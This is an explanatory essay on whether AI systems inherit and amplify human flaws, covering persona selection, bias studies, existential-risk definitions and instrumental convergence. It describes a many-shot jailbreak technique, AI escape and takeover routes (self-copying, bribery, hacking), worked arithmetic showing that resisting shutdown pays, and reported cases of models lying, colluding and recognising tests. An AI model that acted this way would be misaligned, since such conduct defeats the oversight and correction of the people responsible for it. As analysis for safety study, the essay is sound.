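# Whether AI reproduces and amplifies human flaws, and whether that is an existential risk

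## What the claim says and how human traits could enter an AI system

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Developers train them on an enormous collection of documents, mostly human writing, by gradually adjusting the settings of a large network to improve its predictions. The assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. The models learn more than grammar and facts from that writing. Psychologists who test them with classic experiments find some of the same errors of judgment that people make, and the assistants sometimes produce language that sounds frustrated or panicked.

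Researchers disagree about how much it matters if AI reproduces human flaws. The most alarming view is that AI systems learn these flaws from human writing, amplify them, and could thereby cause human extinction or another loss from which humanity would never recover.

### Four claims in one

That view packs together four claims:

1. AI systems reproduce human traits.
2. They amplify those traits. A trait becomes stronger in the model, or in the people who use it, than it was in the people or text from which the model learned it.
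3. The amplified traits could cause an existential catastrophe.
4. This is the main danger from AI and not a side issue.

AI could reproduce human flaws without amplifying them. A model might, for example, misjudge risks exactly as badly as the average person does. AI could also amplify a flaw without creating an existential risk. If a model exaggerated a human prejudice and treated millions of job applicants unfairly, that would be a grave wrong, but society could still discover and correct it. And even if inherited flaws could end civilisation, some other danger might be much more likely to do so, such as a government using perfectly obedient AI to hold power forever.

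Two recent works each defend only part of the list. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that AI reproduces and amplifies human flaws, and they call bias in AI "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". They worry about hiring, lending, medical advice and legal decisions, and make no case about extinction. They also report biases with no evident human source, such as a preference for machine-written over human-written text. These flaws are hard to call inherited.

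Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that models inherit "humanlike motivations" from their training text, and that a very capable system with, for instance, a paranoid or violent personality could act on it to the point of exterminating humanity. Amodei considers this a real possibility but rejects the idea that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. Besides inherited flaws, the essay treats terrorism, dictatorship and economic upheaval as serious dangers.

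That argument also does not depend on amplification in the strict sense, in which the trait itself grows stronger. The "powerful AI" Amodei describes could run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, so a resentment of ordinary human strength would have far more effect than it does in one person. People often call this amplification too, but evidence that a trait acts in more places is not evidence that it has grown stronger, or the reverse.

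### Errors of judgment, motives and the failings of groups

"Human flaws" is also a loose phrase. It covers at least three kinds of trait, and they would do harm in quite different ways.

Some human flaws are cognitive biases, which are errors of judgment that consistently lean in one direction, unlike random mistakes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that sounds better with a "90% survival rate" than with a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions mean the same. Because such errors lean one way, experimenters can measure them in a model. For example, they ask it what share of a budget to allocate, then ask again after first raising the question of whether the share should be more than 74%. If the irrelevant number pulls the answers upward, the model shows anchoring bias, and the size of the shift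 gives a score between −1 and 1.

Greater ability might correct a framing error, but it would not obviously remove motives such as self-preservation, love of power and resentment, which concern what someone wants. An office worker who loses a promotion to a rival, and then deliberately fails to pass on the rival's messages, may have excellent judgment. A cleverer worker with the same aim would be better at the sabotage.

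Some failings occur only in groups. Suppose someone emails ten colleagues asking for one of them to report a broken fire door. Each assumes that another will do it, so nobody does. This can happen even if none of them is foolish or ill-intentioned. Conformity works similarly, as when everyone at a meeting privately doubts a plan but nods anyway. A single model answering a single question cannot fail in these ways, because such failures require several agents, whether people, AI systems or a mixture.

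The debate often shifts from one kind of trait to another. For instance, Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe experiments in which language models rated their own writing above that of other models, even when human judges found the texts equally good. They call this a self-serving bias, which suggests a motive, but the experiments showed only that the ratings were lopsided. A model could rate its own writing higher without any wish to win, for example if it scored familiar phrasing highly.

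Misalignment is a separate idea from all of these. An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or a system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. In one experiment showing the second, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That failure is not recognisably human. A model can also have a human flaw without being misaligned, as when the survival-rate wording sways its answer. The two ideas can overlap when a model inherits human motives. A model that had learned to resent its developers, and acted on that resentment,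 would have a human flaw and be misaligned.

### How a model learns from human writing

Developers train a leading model in two broad stages. In the first, called pre-training, the network processes a vast collection of mostly human-written text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the piece that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computing, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but is not tailored to a particular use.

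Few developers want a text predictor for its own sake, but they start with one because predicting text well requires many other abilities. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without something like the procedure for multiplication. Similarly, predicting text about people requires something like a model of their minds. The paper includes a short story written in part by one of Anthropic's base models, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She does not know that David has been seeking the same job for months.

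David could write a glowing reference, a lukewarm one or none, and any of these would make a grammatical story. To judge which is likely, a predictor has to keep track of what David wants, what Linda does not know, and how people in that position tend to behave. In the story, David sends a lukewarm reference, and Linda's chances fade. A theory of ambition, or a workable approximation to one, helps the model predict the next sentence, even though nobody programmed it in.

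Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, built a miniature case in which one can check this. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia by three types of author. One type believes a certain set of statements, another believes a different set, and the last believes everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 ten-statement articles from this encyclopedia, without ever telling it which type of author had produced which article. The best forecast in such a world is an average over the possible authors, with each author's habits weighted by how well that author fits the text so far:

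P(next | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next | author, text so far)

So a good predictor has to infer the author's type, and the network did. A simple readout of its internal state at the fifth item of an article identified the author's type 98% of the time. That is about as well as an ideal reader could do if the two sets of statements are equally large and do not overlap, because an author who believes both sets will occasionally pick five statements in a row from one of them by chance. The information also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for the first type of author, 89% of the time it generated statements which that type believes.

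In this toy example, the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs and could write as any of the three. Andreas concludes only that language models can simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts, not that they are human-like in general. A model can write a resentful character without being resentful. A trait matters in practice only if it carries over from the characters a model can write to the behaviour of the assistant people use.

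That depends largely on post-training, the later stage that turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rewards some outputs and penalises others. The scores may come from human raters or automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, a character with traits and aims, from the many that pre-training supplied.

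Human weaknesses can also enter at this stage through the raters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human raters that their answers were right, without making the answers any more correct. The raters rewarded persuasiveness because they could not always tell it from truth, so the systems did not have to learn it from examples in human writing.

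Researchers can test how much each stage contributes, at least for errors of judgment. Itzhak and colleagues took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two collections of example answers that developers had used to turn them into assistants. They trained each base model on each collection three times, to account for chance, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models that shared only the example answers. The team concluded that the biases originate in pre-training and that later training modifies them.

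Later training can still change a model's biases a great deal. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether one already believes its conclusion, the original T5 scored −0.03 before later training and 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. With scores near zero, the base models did not visibly have the bias, so "planted" here refers to a hidden disposition that the researchers infer from the overall pattern. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one earlier experiment in which biases of older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which later training introduced biases that the base model lacked. Both models in the swapping experiment were also small, and their later training was light by current standards. In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic notes that post-training grew substantially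 during 2025 and asks whether models will become less like human characters as it grows further. The finding that pre-training dominates may therefore not apply to the largest systems.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, or that its potential to develop in a good direction will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is that humanity survives but stagnates permanently, for instance because it never rebuilds after a collapse. The third is that it reaches the height of its technological powers in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The fourth is that it reaches that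 height with good prospects and then permanently ruins them.

Existential risks include some outcomes in which people are still alive. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts thousands of years, until a supervolcano destroys the harvests and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but humanity had already lost most of what it had to lose once the regime became inescapable.

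Permanence is hard to define, however. If the regime leaves a slight chance of escape and people do eventually get out, the loss was not permanent, and on Bostrom's wording it becomes unclear whether a catastrophe ever happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore suggest defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's worth multiplied by its probability. A regime with one chance in a hundred of ending, and nothing of worth while it lasts, would destroy 99% of the expected value that depended on freedom, whatever happened later. This definition matters for AI because the feared outcomes are not all sudden or lethal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The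 severe versions range from the marginalisation of humanity to its extinction, and experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are.

A looser use of "existential" has caused much confusion. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay reprinted from The Conversation, a member of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston dismisses the extinction scenarios and argues that AI is a danger "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". In this view, humanity will survive but be diminished. People who hand their decisions to algorithms will get worse at making them, recommendation engines will leave less room for happy accidents, and students who no longer write essays will lose a way of learning to think. The headline of Vox's *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk* (2024) uses the word in a similar way, adding that the risk is "not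 the one you think".

This usage has precedent in existential philosophy, which is concerned with what it is like to live a finite and precarious life. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom's field for taking over the word while ignoring that philosophy. But evidence that AI threatens how people understand themselves does not establish that it threatens whether they have a future. Bostrom's definition would apply if people came to rely on AI so heavily that they permanently lost the ability to govern themselves, but that claim needs its own argument.

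### Where the positions part

There are four competing positions. The first is that AI inherits human failings and makes them more dangerous. The second is that the danger comes from goals unlike ours, which a system could acquire without copying human vices. The third is that the danger comes from the people and institutions that build and use AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds this view, and in an interview with New Humanist (2024) she called AI systems "mathematical mirrors of our minds". The fourth is that human likeness makes AI safer, which some researchers think because people have long experience of human faults. The disagreement depends on four questions of fact: whether models share human errors of judgment, and show them more strongly; whether harmful motives come from human writing or from training for reward; whether people and AI agents amplify each other's flaws; and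 whether human-like flaws would persist in more capable systems and could then cause a catastrophe.

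## The case that AI inherits human failings and makes them more dangerous

The argument begins with human history. From 1959 to 1961, tens of millions of people starved in China after Mao Zedong's government forced farmers into communes. Local officials wanted to please their superiors and feared punishment, so they greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy, Mao dismissed him. Pride, fear and the wish to please are common in any office, but in this case they helped to kill millions of people because hardly anyone could check them.

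Language models learn about such motives from human writing and may come to act on them. A very capable AI system could also hold more power than any ruler has had, with fewer people able to refuse, resist or replace it. If both happen, AI could cause a catastrophe with only the vices that people already have.

### Fewer checks than people face

Dictators depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can leak documents, and they eventually grow old and die. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes how an AI system might escape these limits. It could copy itself onto as many computers as it could get hold of. It could pay people, influence leaders or break into critical infrastructure until robots could do the physical work, after which it would no longer need human labour.

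Bengio and colleagues also point out that bargains between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Large imbalances of power between human groups "have generally turned out badly for the underdog". People have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to, because those species could not stop them.

Few people have both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. Amodei gives the example that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign lasted nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, was a rare exception. Amodei worries that malicious people could use an AI system's expertise in place of their own. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that is itself malicious, since its skill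 would come from training rather than from decades of stable, cooperative life.

Amodei doubts that AI systems would restrain each other as people do, because people vary enormously while AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may be built from a handful of base models. These systems could all go wrong in the same way at the same time.

### How a character gets into the assistant

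The persona selection model is the most detailed account of how human failings could reach AI assistants. Marks and colleagues, who named the theory in February 2026, don't claim that the idea is original. They credit Andreas and several others, including the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who in 2023 described chatbots as playing roles.

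The theory distinguishes the language model from "the Assistant", the character in a chat transcript who answers the user. In the formal statement by Marks and colleagues, it works like this:

1. Pre-training teaches the model a probability distribution over personas. This includes many guesses about what the Assistant is like, for example helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training examples serve as evidence about which guess is right. When developers train the model to give a certain answer to a certain request, every character who would probably have answered that way becomes more probable, and the rest become less so.
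3. The result is still a distribution and not one fixed character. Chance and the content of a conversation therefore continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. To predict what the system will do, one asks what that character would do.

The third step explains a known way of getting round safety training. A user fills the prompt with dozens of invented exchanges in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests. The model treats them as overwhelming evidence that this assistant agrees to everything, so it agrees to the user's next harmful request too.

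Some of the evidence for the theory comes from training on harmless material. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. The training hadn't covered the number of states, but a writer who used those bird names probably lived when there were 38, and the model seems to have learned to imitate such a writer in other ways too.

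Assistants also show human habits that nobody obviously trained into them. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would make a delivery in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicked language while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning got worse when it did. The Gemini case is more relevant to the inheritance argument than the blazer, because it resembles a human weakness and made the model perform worse. Marks and colleagues think the model is probably predicting how a person in the Assistant's position would react.

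In another of their examples, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway machine in writing about AI takeover. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from text. The example is good evidence about where a model gets the words for a villain, but it is poor evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers supplied that premise.

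Lu and colleagues looked inside several models and found a direction in their internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, before any post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. When the team pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, the model appeared to stop identifying as an AI, and emotional conversations could cause a milder drift of the same kind. This fits the theory well, though Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may be biased. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, in which case researchers would find mostly reused ones.

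### The update in numbers

The second step of the theory is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(character | behaviour) = P(character) × P(behaviour | character) ÷ P(behaviour)

Suppose a model allows for only three kinds of Assistant: good, careless and malicious. Developers train it on an example in which a user asks for ordinary code and the Assistant inserts a security hole without mentioning it. A good Assistant would hardly ever do this, a careless one might, and a malicious one often would. The numbers below are invented, but the calculation follows the theory.

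| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the insecure code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.53 |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.27 |

The products add up to 0.045, the overall probability of the behaviour. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The malicious character is now about 13 times as probable as before, although the training involved only code. A malicious character also lies, threatens and sabotages, so the model should now behave worse in conversations unrelated to programming. Experimenters have observed this spread and call it emergent misalignment.

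More examples make the effect stronger. If each one counts as independent evidence, the probability of the malicious character rises from 0.02 before any examples to just under 0.50 after two, equal to that of the careless character, and to 0.89 after five.

Suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to show students what a security hole looks like. All three characters would supply it, say with probability 0.95. The products are then 0.855, 0.076 and 0.019, and dividing by their total of 0.95 gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the same probabilities as before. They don't change because behaviour that all three characters are equally likely to show is no evidence about which one is present. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. Developers use this by rewording training prompts to ask for the unwanted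 behaviour, a technique known as inoculation prompting.

But the result depends heavily on the middle column. If careless programmers were as likely as malicious ones to write the code, at 0.60 each, the careless character would remain four times as probable as the malicious one, however many examples followed. The theory therefore predicts broad malice only where the model treats the flaw as more typical of sabotage than of sloppiness. Researchers can't simply read those likelihoods off a network, so it is easy to choose them after seeing the result. Predictions written down before an experiment test the theory much better.

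Real training is also not exactly Bayesian. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of the theory, in which post-training only reweights characters that already exist, somewhat too strong. Some internal features appear only after post-training, and small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain skills they did not have before. It is also unclear whether the Assistant's aims are the only aims in the system.

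### What an inherited character might do

In Amodei's version of the argument, the variety of human motives in the training text is itself a source of danger. An older line of thought holds that capable AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei objects that this assumes a machine with one narrow goal, which it pursues with perfect consistency, while real models are "vastly more psychologically complex". Amodei describes several ways in which an inherited character could turn dangerous:

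- A model has read many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and might come to expect the same of itself.
- It might take a moral idea to an extreme, for example by deciding that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals or have driven species to extinction.
- It might develop an unstable personality, for instance a paranoid one.
- It might be power-hungry by character, as some people enjoy the idea of being an "evil mastermind" more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

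These examples do not all illustrate inherited flaws equally well. Paranoia and love of power are plainly human failings, but rebellion stories pass on people's fears about machines rather than people's own behavior. The moral extremist starts from concern for animals, which most people consider a virtue, and becomes dangerous because nothing limits the conclusion it draws from that concern.

Marks and colleagues add resentment to the failings a model might inherit. People usually believe they deserve moral consideration, so a model that represents the Assistant as human-like may also represent it as believing this about itself. If the Assistant does menial work it never agreed to, the model may predict that the Assistant resents it and produce the behaviour of a resentful person, including sabotage. This could happen whether or not the system has feelings. Training the Assistant to deny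 that it matters morally might not help, because the model could represent the Assistant as lying under pressure. Marks and colleagues report that, in their experience, Claude Opus 4.6 does not express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

Inherited motives could also lead to disaster without any rebellion by AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that models trained to imitate people "may absorb all-too-human goals in the process", such as persuasion. He imagined hundreds of millions of people talking daily to chatbots that had picked up both a point of view and an urge to win others over to it. Public hostility towards China might then rise gradually, and with it the chance of a nuclear war, although nobody had intended either.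 The scenario is speculative, and Russell did not estimate its probability, but it shows how an ordinary human habit could become dangerous at that scale.

The habit matters in such cases because it would be the system's own. An AI career adviser that merely copied its clients might want a promotion for itself, instead of wanting its clients to be promoted as a good adviser would.

Amodei argues only that training produces many strange behaviours, that some of them will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. As models become more capable, they can harm more people, from individuals to, perhaps, all of humanity. Amodei compares this with bringing up children. Most people learn not to hurt others, but a few cause severe harm because of an abnormal brain, a trauma, a grievance or a bad environment. Testing before release may miss similar faults in a model, since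 Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests.

This reasoning is hard to refute because it supports only a modest claim, that an inherited character could cause a catastrophe. It cannot show how likely that is. Amodei also thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively.

### Bengio and Gawdat

Two other well-known figures give inheritance a part in the danger, but neither holds the whole position.

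Bengio thinks that AI systems could acquire a dangerous drive to preserve themselves by imitating people, who want to live, or by learning to maximise reward. Communications of the ACM reports his view that models show human behaviours such as deception because developers train them to imitate or please humans. But in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues give a different "principal reason" to expect self-preservation. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so survival is useful for almost any goal, and it could work that out without copying people's fear of death.

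As a remedy, Bengio proposes building AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals in the world. Futurism quotes a comparison that likens today's AI to "an actor trained to imitate or please people (including sociopaths)" and the system Bengio wants to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Bengio seems to think that bad human examples are only part of the problem, since better examples might otherwise be enough to fix it.

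Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer at Google's research arm X and author of the book *Scary Smart*, puts much more weight on human example. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, he writes that AI will learn to think like "economists, sales executives, soldiers, politicians and corporations" rather than like the average person. He argues that developers build AI to sell, spy, gamble and kill, and that it will overlook whatever those professions do not measure, just as they do. He also asks what a machine will think of humanity after seeing how people treat cows and chickens, or after people treat the machine itself as a slave.

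This claim is about selection as much as inheritance. A model trained on everything humanity has written might still resemble a salesman if its owners reward selling. Gawdat is nevertheless hopeful, arguing that people should raise AI as they would a child, by rewarding good uses with their attention and shunning bad ones, and that a superior intelligence will in any case arrive at values that are "pro-life" and favour abundance. Gawdat gives no evidence for that last belief, and anyone who rejects it is left with a much darker forecast.

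### When the failing is a bias

Marin-Llobet and colleagues make the case from psychology and worry more about distorted judgment than about dangerous motives. Years before ChatGPT, researchers had found that the statistics of words in large text collections reproduce people's unconscious associations, including those about race and gender. Developers hoped to remove such biases by aligning models with human preferences, but the people whose preferences they used have the same biases.

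According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, alignment training teaches a model to give the fair answer when someone asks about prejudice directly, while the underlying association still affects its decisions. Many people also sincerely reject prejudice and still act on it. Users then pick up the model's biases, their decisions produce new data, and developers train the next model on that data, so each generation would be more biased than the last.

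The paper is a short commentary on other people's experiments, and it offers evidence only for the separate steps in this process. The full cycle, in which a model's bias spreads to its users and then makes the next model more biased, is a forecast.

It is also a forecast about fairness, public safety and democracy rather than extinction, and the remedies Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose reflect that. They want a public register of biases, minimum standards that tighten over time like those for refrigerators, a tax like the one on cars that waste fuel, and shared legal liability. They admit that these measures may prove "laughably inadequate". All of the measures depend on regulators still being there to notice the damage and correct it over a period of years.

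Biased AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if several other conditions were met. The systems would have to influence decisions on which humanity's future depends, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons or trust a more powerful AI. They would have to make the same mistakes, since otherwise one system could catch another's. People would have to miss the error until it was too late, and the result would have to be permanent.

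The last premise makes a large difference. Suppose a government asks three advisers whether a radar signal is an attack and follows the majority. Each adviser is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the advisers are three copies of one model with the same tendency to see hostile intent, the figure stays at 10%, and their agreement gives false reassurance. Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already rely on just a few models, but they do not assert the other premises, which need separate evidence.

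### Human writing also contains restraint

The weakest step in the argument is from "models learn from human writing" to "models acquire human vices". The same writing includes apologies, medical ethics, peace treaties, parenting advice and many stories in which the tyrant loses. A model that learns from it can simulate a nurse as well as a torturer, and learning from human writing does not by itself determine which one the model will act like when it answers a user.

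The persona selection model does not settle the question either. In the worked example, the good character began at 0.90, and only a particular kind of training lowered it. Better training material should have the opposite effect, and there is some evidence that it does. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of AI behaviour to the pre-training text. The finished assistant behaved worse after descriptions of bad behaviour were added and better after descriptions of good behaviour were added.

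In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of Berkeley and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind go further and argue that imitation is protective. They write that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. On this argument, better imitation should make a system safer, because a system that seized control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person.

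There are two good replies. First, nobody has ever had a realistic chance of total control, so the historical record may reflect a lack of opportunity more than a lack of will. An AI that faithfully imitated an ambitious general, but had powers no general has had, might do things no general has done. Second, permanent rule over humanity would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction, and many people in history would have been glad to rule permanently, though few would choose to kill everyone.

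Much human restraint also comes from outside the person. An accountant may be honest partly because auditors check the books, and a president may leave office partly because the army would not support a coup. A model can be trained on everything written about auditors and constitutions without being answerable to either. If it inherits only the decency people show when nobody is watching, it may be less decent than average human conduct suggests.

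Post-training leaves a distribution over characters, so a dangerous one might be very rare and still appear. If it appeared in one run out of 100,000, a million simultaneous runs would include about ten dangerous ones. That need not be a disaster, because the other 999,990 could help to find and stop them, as ordinary people do with violent criminals. Their success would depend partly on the available weapons. Amodei worries that some technologies favour attackers so strongly that a few bad systems could do enormous damage despite many good ones.

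The protection that Cohen and Hutter describe is also limited to systems that learn by imitating people, and they say that other types of AI do deserve concern. Today's leading models begin as imitators, but developers then train them with rewards for results. That training can favour behaviour that few people would show, so the protection weakens as a model receives more of it.

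## The case that the danger is goals unlike ours

An AI system could be dangerous without having any human vice. Suppose a company builds one to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. That goal involves no hatred, pride or love of power. But more computers would produce more digits, and the company might one day switch the computers off. A system clever enough to understand both facts has a reason to get hold of more computers and to stop people from interfering. If it could outwit everyone who tried to stop it, people might permanently lose control of the world.

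This argument is older than today's language models. It combines a claim about which goals an intelligent system can have with a claim about what the system will do to achieve them.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

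By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A highly intelligent being could use that skill for a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, as well as for a good one. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Many people would call this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning around it, for example by getting all his operations scheduled for Tuesdays.

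Bostrom also grants that there may be moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, but a system could be a superb planner and still lack the ability to understand them. The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and one whose urgent goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

These arguments suggest that a highly intelligent AI could be a paperclip maker, but they give little idea of how likely training is to produce one. Bostrom guessed that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values. Language models complicate that guess, because training on human text has turned out to be a fairly easy way to get human-like behaviour, whatever lies behind it.

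Bostrom also allowed that an AI could inherit human motives. A digital copy of a person's brain might keep that person's motives even after someone made it far more intelligent. A language model is an awkward case in between, because it learned from what people wrote, but nobody copied it from a brain or wrote its goals by hand.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play when it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. It will also try to copy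 itself onto other machines and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The resemblance to a sociopath is only in behaviour. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to fill in forms. His own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

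Suppose the operators of two otherwise unrelated systems plan to switch them off in ten days. One system's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it calculates a trillion a day. The other's goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay correctly, and it has a 20% chance of doing so in ten days. Running for 1,000 days would raise that chance to 90%, or to 99% with ten times the equipment. Suppose also that an attempt to prevent the shutdown works half the time, and that if it fails, the operators switch the system off before it has achieved anything. These figures are illustrative.

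| What the system does | Expected digits of pi | Chance of a correct sand count |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts shutdown after 10 days | 10 trillion | 20% |
| Tries to prevent shutdown | 500 trillion | 45% |
| Tries to prevent shutdown and, if it succeeds, gets ten times the equipment | 5,000 trillion | 49.5% |

Both systems do best by resisting and getting more equipment, although neither calculation includes fear of death, ambition or dislike of people. A goal with no upper limit, such as the pi system's, justifies resisting even when success is very unlikely. For the pi system, resistance is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of working, or 0.1% if success would also bring the extra computers. The sand counter needs a chance of more than 20% even if success would bring the extra equipment, because it can achieve at most one correct count and already has a fair chance of doing so.

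By the same arithmetic, good behaviour can be weak evidence of safety. If resistance had only a 0.05% chance of working, both systems would accept shutdown and look obedient. Bostrom warns that such a system could abruptly turn on people once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

A system might also resist attempts to change its goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. While it still loves books, the agent would consider that future terrible, so it would try to prevent the change if it saw it coming. Similarly, a system that expected its developers to retrain it might try to stop them.

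But convergence has exceptions. Bostrom notes that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks advanced technology or faces equally powerful rivals. Even intelligence is not always useful. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A system also would not take over the world just because power would help it. It would have to choose its actions by their consequences, have a realistic chance of winning, and not care enough about anything a takeover would destroy to hold back.

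Today's models sometimes use ruthless means to reach a goal. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. This fits the convergence argument, since collusion and lying were useful for making a profit, but it also fits the inheritance argument, since human writing describes many merchants who did the same.

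### The warning against reading people into machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned in a chapter written for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that people would misjudge AI by imagining it as a person (Yudkowsky, 2006). He gave the example of old science fiction magazine covers, some of which showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had probably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. She seemed attractive to them, and they treated this as a fact about her that any creature would notice.

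Yudkowsky argues that people predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. He says this worked for our ancestors because every powerful intelligence they met was another human, with the same basic emotions. The habit persists even when people know they are not dealing with a human. Barrett and Keil told subjects stories about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and the subjects still pictured it in strongly human terms.

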